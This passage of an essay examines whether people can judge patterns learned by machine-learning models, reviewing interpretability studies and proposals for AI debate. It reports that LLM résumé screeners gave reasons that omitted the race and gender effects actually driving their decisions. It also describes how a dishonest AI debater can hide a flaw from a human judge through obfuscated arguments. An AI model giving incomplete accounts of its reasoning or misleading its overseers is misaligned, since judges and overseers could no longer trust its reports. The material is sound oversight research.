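Without a warning, heat maps and concepts lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. People therefore noticed something, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Among people who saw heat maps, the warning changed neither median, so they still did not reject the faulty model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rated the faulty model low, probably because they could then ask about the right concept.

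Medians on a five-point scale leave out a lot of information. People who had a warning but no explanation even preferred the faulty model, so a one-point difference may mean little. Still, if feature-level explanations made shortcuts obvious, the ratings of sound and faulty models should have differed much more.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a way to score any type of explanation on how well it detects unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types may be effective after all. But even when an explanation differs between a sound model and a faulty one, a person may not notice the difference or know what it means, especially when they have only one of the two models to look at.

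### One bedroom and three bathrooms

A shortcut in an image model is hard to see, so people might do better with a model simple enough to show in full on a screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. Some saw the model's weights as well as its predictions, while others saw only the predictions. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

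The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The difference, calculated from the reported test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations in that experiment and about 0.3 in the second, in which 750 people judged the same apartments at lower prices.

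People who saw the weights of a two-feature version of the model were better at guessing what it would predict, but understanding how it worked did not help them notice where it would go wrong.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, which had 800 participants, the effect of seeing the weights returned, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations, but it essentially vanished among people who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

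These experiments tested whether people notice an odd case, which is easier than noticing a shortcut. Most people presumably know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, so they had the background knowledge that is missing according to premise 3. Many still didn't use it until someone drew their attention to the rooms.

The researchers, however, found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They saw how much it added to the price for a bathroom and made up an apartment to exploit that. Visible weights can therefore help someone who is looking for a fault, even if they distract someone who is estimating prices.

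### The source tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success of this kind also came from researchers looking for faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses very well in held-out pictures.

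Heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older model relied mostly on the lower left corner for some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag there giving the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared almost only on horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model became much less sure that it saw a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

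Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts them into groups of similar ones. It found four groups for the older model's horse pictures. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding scenery in another. It relied on the tag in the other two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. A person could look at a few examples from each group and decide whether the model was using a good basis for its answer.

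With the program, the team also found that the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from strips along the edges of the pictures. They had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. The team had added the strips to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes the strips were mostly plain blue. When the team filled in the edges differently, the network's predictions changed considerably.

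This is good evidence that people can recognise an unsound pattern once they see it. Anyone can identify a source tag and knows that it is not part of a horse. The tag is also easy to cut out of an image or paste into one. But the study did not test users, so it did not measure how often people miss a shortcut when they look through heat maps. The blue strips show that even specialists searching for shortcuts can miss one.

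Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people do a task better than they would with the model alone, not just by whether it makes them trust the model more. They describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues that met this standard, in which people had to name the species of a tree from a picture of a single leaf. People who saw only the model's answers did about as well as the model, apparently because they trusted it too readily, while those who also saw explanations did better than the model. It probably helped that people can compare the shapes of leaves without any training in botany.

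Experts do not always gain as much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they saw heat maps too. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons already knew a lot about brain scans, so the heat maps may have had little to add.

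### Rejecting the odd and accepting the plausible

People judge an explanation by what they already believe, which can lead to both of the mistakes described earlier. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied this at a public employment agency in Europe. Counsellors judged whether a newly registered person had a low, medium or high risk of being out of work for a year or more. A model made a prediction from 95 features, and the counsellor could keep or change it. The counsellor then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

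At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that had counted most towards the prediction. Wan and colleagues inferred from the counsellors' decisions that seven facts influenced them most, including a person's age, whether they received a certain welfare benefit, and whether they had previously been unemployed for a long time.

Explanations that matched these beliefs made counsellors more confident. The researchers compared cases in which at least four of the seven facts were among the features that counted most with cases in which none were. The gap in confidence between the two groups was 0.28 points larger at the centres that showed explanations than at the other centres. This figure fell to 0.03 points when the second group also included cases with one or two of the facts, so only a complete mismatch made much difference. There were also signs that explanations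 with little in common with counsellors' beliefs made them less confident than no explanation.

A counsellor who loses confidence in a prediction because its reasons are unfamiliar may reject it even if it is correct. The study did not measure such rejections directly. It measured confidence in the final assessment but not its accuracy, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. Each group had only three job centres, so differences between the centres might also have affected the result, though Wan and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect grew with the degree of overlap.

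Judging patterns by prior beliefs sometimes works. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about pneumonia. But they would have been much less likely to question a false rule that agreed with their beliefs, and they might have dismissed a true rule that sounded just as strange.

There is more evidence that people accept patterns too easily. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust a system more than they should, even when its advice is wrong. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants predicted that a system would be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, when it was right in only 42.9 per cent. In the hotel review study, randomly shaded words also made people follow the model, which suggests that an explanation need not be persuasive to have this effect.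 The engineering students show how easily people can invent a story for a pattern they do not understand.

### From ten words to ten thousand features

Premise 3 is too strong for patterns that depend on a few features people can name. Someone who knows the subject and is looking for faults can often judge such a pattern, as with the source tag and the price of a bathroom. But being able to name a feature is not enough. Everyone in the hotel experiments could read "Chicago", but few could say why it mattered, and the same is true of the shoe-tying knot. People can also have the right knowledge and not think to use it.

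Premise 3 is much more plausible for the harder version of the lender's case. Suppose a loan officer asks which ten features most affected one defaulter's score in the model with 10,000 weak, equally weighted features. These would be the features with the most extreme values, about 3.6 standard deviations from the middle. A value that far above the middle is only about 15 per cent more common among defaulters than one equally far below it. On average, about 5.4 of the ten features would point towards default and 4.6 towards repayment. Together, the ten would contribute about 2.5 points to an average total of 200.

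The list would be accurate and each item might be easy to understand, but an officer who understood all ten would know the reasons for little more than 1 per cent of the score. The outcome would depend almost entirely on the other 9,990 features, none of which would matter enough on its own to investigate. Grouping the explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, could still help if many features shared a cause that someone could name, such as a new camera. But if the features had thousands of separate causes, there might be no small set of groups for a person to examine.

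None of these experiments directly tests whether people can predict which patterns will last. A direct test would give people several models with the same score on held-out data, some of which later fail when conditions change. One group would see only the scores, another would also see explanations, and both would predict which models will fail. The study of dog breeds, in which the researchers planted faults in some of the models, came closest. Some explanations helped its participants tell sound models from faulty ones, but only slightly, even though the faults were simple ones that anyone could have named.

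## Putting the pattern into terms people can check

The people in those experiments mostly had to judge a model by the features it used. A pattern that makes no sense as a list of features may still make sense when restated in other terms, and premise 4 holds only if such restatements fail. Whether a restatement works depends more on how many separate things in the world underlie the features than on how many features the model uses.

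### One cause or thousands

In the lender's model with 10,000 equally useful features, the summed score is right 97.7 per cent of the time. Suppose an explanation names 20 of the features. Someone who added up only those 20 would be right Φ(0.02 × √20), or 53.6 per cent, of the time, and would agree with the model's decisions no more often than that. To be right 90 per cent of the time, they would need about 4,100 features. Choosing the features more carefully would not reduce that number, because all of them are equally useful.

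Now suppose that all 10,000 features have one hidden cause, carelessness. Careless people tie the suspect knot, press too hard with the pen and scatter commas over the form. Suppose also that every defaulter is careless and every repayer is careful. The arithmetic stays the same, and the list of 20 features is as useless as before, but the word "carelessness" now explains the whole score. It lets a loan officer think about whether the pattern will hold in the future, which the list did not. Careless people who move across the river will probably stay careless, but if banks start to collect repayments automatically, carelessness may stop leading to default.

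A pattern has a compact cause if a few things that people can name account for most of what it predicts. At the other extreme, each feature may correlate with the outcome for a different reason. For example, thousands of DNA variants may each affect body weight in a slightly different way. An accurate explanation of such a pattern would be about as long as the model.

The officer would also have to check that "carelessness" is the right name for the pattern, since a blurry camera could shift thousands of features at once too. One way is to measure carelessness separately, for instance by asking previous landlords how often each applicant lost their keys. If the name is right, the score should rise and fall with the landlords' answers, and the 10,000 features should add almost nothing to the prediction once the officer has a good measure of carelessness.

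### Using a simpler model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the lender should not try to explain a complicated model at all. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

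A model that imitates another can also match its predictions while using different information. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. A second model could therefore copy their predictions fairly well by using race. Someone who used the second model to explain a prediction would then tell the defendant that it was based on his race, although the original model never used race.

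Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, and she denies that such models are usually less accurate when the features are meaningful. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of another arrest, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that three rules are just as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. The shorter model also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

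Her other example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the learning methods performed within 1 per cent of each other. The large gains came when the team read a model's results, noticed false assumptions about how the data had been produced, and prepared the data again. In the end, the most accurate models used a small number of meaningful features.

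The grid project suggests why simple models do so well on tables of records. People had already spent a long time reducing messy tickets and accounts to a few quantities that mattered, which amounts to finding a compact cause by hand. Medical records gave a similar result. A readable model with 46 features predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as neural networks had on an earlier set of patients.

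But simple and complex models may also be equally accurate because nobody can predict the outcome very well. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This is informative because she has worked on so many, but they were mostly problems whose features already had names. In contrast, a score built from the few genetic variants that pass a strict test predicts body weight much worse than one that adds up a million.

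Rudin's argument is weakest when a single feature means nothing by itself, as with a pixel. Nobody could write three useful rules of the form "if pixel 4,012 is dark". She accepts that complex networks brought major gains in computer vision and that a readable model is harder to define there, though she thinks researchers can build in some kinds of readability without losing accuracy. Her advice is easy for the lender to follow. It can fit a short model to income, debts and past payments, and if that model predicts as well as the one with 10,000 features, the lender can ignore the commas. If the short model predicts worse, the lender still has to decide how to interpret the difference.

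### Finding words for a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a procedure for naming the patterns a model finds in pixels. They applied it to judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, about which defendants to jail before trial. By law, judges are supposed to base this decision on the defendant's risk. The researchers trained a network to predict the judge's decision, not the defendant's behaviour, from the police photograph alone.

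The photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in judges' decisions that any of the researchers' models could predict. The quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

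Age, gender, race, skin colour and four impressions that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, so these known effects did not account for most of the pattern. People who looked at the photographs and guessed the judge's decision did only a little better than chance, and the network still predicted well after the researchers allowed for those guesses.

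To find out what else the network used, they proceeded as follows.

1. They took a photograph and altered it to raise the predicted chance of jail as much as possible, then altered it in the other direction. This gave a pair of artificial faces that were otherwise as similar as possible. Two real faces would have differed in too many irrelevant ways.
2. They showed such pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher prediction. The participants earned money for correct guesses and found out after each one whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from modestly above half to nearly 70 per cent.
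3. They asked the participants to describe the difference in words. Many gave the same answer, that one face looked better groomed.
4. They asked a new group of people to rate real photographs for grooming, and found that the ratings went with the network's predictions.
5. They made new pairs that did not differ in grooming and repeated the process. This time participants named a fuller, heavier face.

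Both traits also correlated with judges' decisions. The jailing rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than for the quarter with the least heavy faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not look for the differences themselves, because a researcher can read almost anything into a pair of faces. The names are more believable than the stories the engineering students invented for "Chicago", both because of this precaution and because the people who rated the photographs in the fourth step had not seen the artificial pairs.

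In a separate experiment, members of the public made hypothetical decisions about defendants whose faces the researchers had altered at random, and they chose to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced ones more often. This shows that a defendant's face can affect such decisions, but the study does not establish that either trait causes judges to release people. The two traits explain more of the network's predictions than any of the older traits except gender. Ludwig and Mullainathan still expect that many others remain to be found.

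Even a name that only partly describes the pattern helps people judge how long it will last. If the county began to let people wash and change before the photograph, grooming would predict the judge's decisions much less accurately, which nobody could have foreseen from a list of pixels.

But the procedure would not work for the lender. The smallest change that turns a typical repayer into a typical defaulter raises each of the 10,000 features by 0.04 standard deviations. Participants who compared two such applications would see no difference they could name, even if carelessness caused every difference. Faces are easier because people effortlessly combine thousands of pixels into one impression, and nobody forms a similar impression from a long list of arrival times and pen pressures.

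### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people have no word for what a model has learned, they may still be able to learn it from examples. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, an AI system that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. It never trained on human games, so it could have picked up ideas that no player had thought of.

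When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of these lists, meaning a set of weights, most of them zero, that one can use to add up the numbers. To find such directions, they used positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had also searched. If z⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the list for a worse line, they looked for the sparsest v that satisfies

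v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A direction that meets this condition measures something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

The team discarded more than 98 per cent of the directions they found. To see which ones they could teach, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

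Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
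| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. In one puzzle from the first round, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. On the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster went from none right out of four to two.

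The experiment had no comparison group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They did run the comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, fell for 2 and stayed the same for 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

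None of the concepts came with a description. Schut and colleagues described one roughly as a manoeuvre of pieces across the whole board, but warned that any such label oversimplifies. The grandmasters therefore learned to apply ideas that neither they nor the researchers could fully state. This matters little in chess, because a player who doubts a move can follow the line and see what happens. A loan officer who had learned from examples how the lender's model tends to decide would predict its decisions better, but could not check in this way whether they were sound.

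### The reasons that résumé screeners left out

A user can ask a language model, which is a network trained on huge amounts of text, for its reasons. If those reasons were complete, all this might be unnecessary. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether they are complete in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had several models decide which job applicants to interview, and gave each model the same résumés under different names so that the applicant seemed to be Black or white, male or female. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

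In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked and interview rates hardly differed. Then Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. In one model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 points to 11. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in one company's description were causing the gap, but it remained about as large after they deleted those phrases.

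Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they decided. For three commercial models, a keyword search and a review by another language model both found no mention of race or gender in that reasoning. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the commercial models, changed its decision when only the name changed. The reasoning for those résumés did not mention race or gender either, and a recruiter who read it would have seen a sensible case about skills and experience each time.

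Karvonen and Marks discovered the effect by swapping the names, which requires no look inside the model. They looked inside to remove it. For each layer of a model, they averaged the internal numbers over made-up texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction u for race and another for gender. If v is the layer's list of numbers at some point in a résumé, v · u measures how far the list lies towards one group or the other, and b is the value halfway between the two groups' averages. The researchers replaced v with

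v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

so that every applicant came out exactly halfway along that direction, and everything else about the list stayed the same.

They could do this only with models whose internal workings are public, and they tried it on four. The gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

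In a further experiment, the researchers used the directions to test what the models' decisions were based on. They removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The models might have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. When the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had built from texts unrelated to colleges, the gap shrank to a small fraction of its size. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college largely as a sign of race.

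### How much of a model people could read

These studies give some reason to look inside a model. Rudin objected that an explanation is a second model, which may not work like the first. A direction is part of the model itself, so anyone who claims to know what it represents can test the claim by changing the direction and checking whether the model's decisions change as the claim implies. The résumé experiments also show that interpreting directions can reveal a decisive fact that the model's own written account leaves out.

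Models also contain more human concepts than one might expect. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could work out the values of many standard chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, even though AlphaZero had never seen a person play. If every concept such systems use were also a human one, people could understand the systems given enough time.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could tell from its early layers, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, whether a position showed a concept such as control of the centre. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may hold the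 same concepts in a form the researchers' method could not read, or they may rely on something players have no word for.

A faithful account might also be too long. Schut and colleagues counted how many independent directions it takes to describe game positions inside AlphaZero. In one of the last layers, it took 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for positions from games between people. They treat these counts only as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, and many of the directions may mean nothing on their own. But even if one in ten meant something, a full account of that layer would list more than 800 ideas, some of which grandmasters can learn only from examples. Ilyas and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about image models that use features people cannot see.

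None of these studies fully explains a model. Schut and colleagues taught 13 concepts, and Ludwig and Mullainathan named two traits. Karvonen and Marks neutralised two directions without knowing what else had shaped the model's decisions. They point out that developers already try to remove race and gender biases, so less familiar biases have probably survived too.

The lender may not need a complete account, though. It can sometimes get a short answer to a question such as "Does the score depend on the camera?" even when the model has no compact cause. The lender could photograph the same thousand applicants with the old camera and a new one, then compare their totals. If the new camera added 0.04 to every feature, each applicant's total would rise by about 400. In a neural network, the lender could average the internal numbers for each camera and neutralise the difference, as Karvonen and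 Marks did with race. For both methods, someone at the lender would first have to suspect that the camera affects the score.

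## Asking other AI systems to help people judge

The lender could ask another AI system to look for weaknesses such as the camera. That system could compare every picture, branch and loan, and report that the suspect knot appears almost only in pictures from one branch. But the lender would then have to decide whether to believe the report, which could be as hard as judging the score.

Researchers have proposed two ways to address this problem. In one, a second AI system looks for faults in the first one's answer while a person judges the argument. In the other, people judge how plausible a set of assumptions is, and machines work out how well the assumptions fit the data. If either method fully worked for patterns like the lender's, premise 4 would be false.

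### Two systems argue and a person judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the first idea, called debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most useful true information. Only one system can win, and developers train both to try. The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

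Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The systems follow only the line of argument on which the choice depends, so a person can judge a short debate about a question whose full answer would be very long. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a beginner who watches two professionals play Go and can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

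Debate looks most promising for the lender if its pattern has a single weakness that a person would recognise. A system trained to find faults might have found the reversed colours in some of Mount Sinai's X-rays before the researchers did, and anyone could have confirmed the fault by comparing two X-rays.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. The researchers had trained it to guess the digit from pixels chosen at random. Two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them.

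In one version of the game, the dishonest program had to name its wrong digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch from one wrong digit to another during the game.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, wrong digit left open | With debate, wrong digit named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
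| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The dishonest program argued once for each of the nine wrong digits, and a picture counts as correct in the last column only if that program lost all nine games. The judge did much better when the dishonest program had to name its digit first, because the honest program could then pick pixels that counted against that digit.

This experiment resembles the lender's problem more than most debates do, because a single pixel is weak evidence and the judge has to combine several. But the judge had already learned from thousands of digits how pixels relate to shapes, while a loan officer doesn't know how commas and pen pressure relate to repayment. The lender could train a network on old loans to act as judge, but would then need to know whether the patterns that network found will last.

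### Thousands of true exhibits on each side

In the lender's model with 10,000 weak features, about 5,080 of a typical defaulter's features point towards default and 4,920 towards repayment. Two systems debating whether she will default could therefore each present thousands of true facts. If each shows the ten features that most favour its side, the ten for default are on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the middle, and the ten for repayment are about as far below it. When the officer adds up all 20 values, the two sets nearly cancel, and the small difference that remains is mostly luck. The officer would be right less than 60 per cent of the time, although the full score is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

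The systems do better if they debate the total instead of showing examples. Irving and colleagues describe a way to do this for counting problems, and it also works for the lender's sum. Suppose an applicant's true total is −200, and one system falsely claims it is +150.

1. The system making the claim states a total for the first 5,000 features and another for the last 5,000. The two must add up to 150, so at least one of them is wrong.
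2. The other system works out the true totals and picks a half that is wrong.
3. The first system splits that half in two and states a total for each part, and the process repeats.
4. After at most 14 splits, only one feature is left. The officer looks up its value on the applicant's form.

The first system could not hide the error by spreading it over all 10,000 features. Each value would then be wrong by only 0.035, but the last remaining value would still differ from the one on the form. The officer needs to check only 14 additions and one entry.

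The same method can check a weight. If the lender estimated the weight on pen pressure by averaging over 80,000 old loans, another 17 splits would lead to a single loan that the officer could look up. The officer can therefore use debate to establish what the model calculated and what the old data contain, even without understanding any of the features.

No form or old loan shows whether pen pressure will still correlate with default next year. Splitting the features into groups does not help much. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about statistics needs groups that the judge can understand. "Columns 1 to 5,000" is clear enough for a sum, but it gives a loan officer no basis for judging whether those columns will keep predicting default.

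One wrong entry is enough to refute a total, but a pattern built from thousands of weak features can still hold when hundreds of them are wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if a debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the method needs experiments. They are sure that it works when a simple operation such as addition can combine the evidence, but not that it works in general.

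One system could also argue that nobody can tell whether the pattern will last. The rules allow a debater to admit ignorance if it can defend that answer against its opponent. This may often be the best answer for the lender, and much better than a confident mistake. But the officer would still be in the position that premise 4 describes. Irving and colleagues did not expect debate alone to solve distribution shift.

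They also worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. The employment counsellors became more confident when an explanation matched their beliefs, which gives some reason for that worry. An officer who already blames carelessness may decide that the system that agrees won the debate.

### Debates about a hidden story

Most later experiments have used questions about a short story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In the first of these, debates with only one or two turns of argument did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), longer debates between people made judges more accurate. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

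*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the AI debaters had practised against copies of themselves. It also cites a study in which both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. This is encouraging, because debate would be of little use if stronger debaters were mainly better at misleading people.

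However, a quotation can settle a question about a story. If one debater says that the captain lied and the other quotes the log that proves he didn't, the judge needs no special knowledge to decide. These experiments test whether debate helps when the evidence is hidden from the judge but easy to understand. The lender's officer has the opposite problem, because he can see every feature but doesn't know what any of them means for next year. A closer test, which none of the story experiments ran, would give debaters a large table of weak features and ask the judge which of two equally accurate models will fail after a known change.

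### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a weakness they found when people debated physics questions in front of judges with little training in physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was flawed, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with a very large number that a quick test has shown not to be prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below a certain size and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take far more computing power than anyone has.

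They also give a method that uses only logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater chooses any statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which one. The debater can defend each claim in a similar way, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

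The honest debater's arguments can look much the same. They may also be long, and one mistake could ruin them. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be an error without saying where. The judge then sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and almost every step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument that is short enough to check or that would take many mistakes to overturn.

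In lending, an obfuscated argument might arise when a critic has seen hundreds of credit models fail after a move to another city and expects this one to fail too. The model's defender claims that each of the 10,000 features works the same way in both cities. The critic thinks this is false for many features but can't say which. If records of the earlier models exist, the officer can check them. Otherwise, the critic has no step-by-step argument to offer, and its best reason is an intuition based on many examples.

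Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and say that debate mainly checks the first kind. One reply under their post says that debate "probably doesn't work very well" for the second. Almost all of the knowledge in the lender's model comes from finding patterns in data.

### Making the critic give probabilities

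The most developed answer to obfuscated arguments is in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw as the critic had to. The prover then picks a claim and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover chose, and gains more for a larger error.

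Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true claim, for which the estimate was wrong by only a tenth. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to a hundredth, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw it cannot find.

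This also makes life harder for an honest prover, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every claim. The honest prover can count on winning only if the argument can stand some doubt, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a condition called stability. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability of

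ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors happen to coincide. A small ρ means a robust argument. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

The lender's score is much less stable if we treat it as a vote among features. The vote is 5,080 to 4,920, so the result changes if about 80 of the 5,080 features flip. That is 1.6 per cent of them, which makes ρ about 63. The definition of ρ assumes that errors occur where they do the most harm. Random changes would mostly cancel out, but a new camera could push many features in the same direction, so the lender can't ignore the worst case.

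The value of ρ has a large effect on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee. In an argument with d levels of smaller claims, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

With three levels, that is 1 in 256 when ρ is 4 and about 1 in 16 million when ρ is 63. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that amount. The paper's bound on the computation this takes is nearly four billion times larger when ρ is 63 than when ρ is 4. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the prover could not present all 10,000 features at once.

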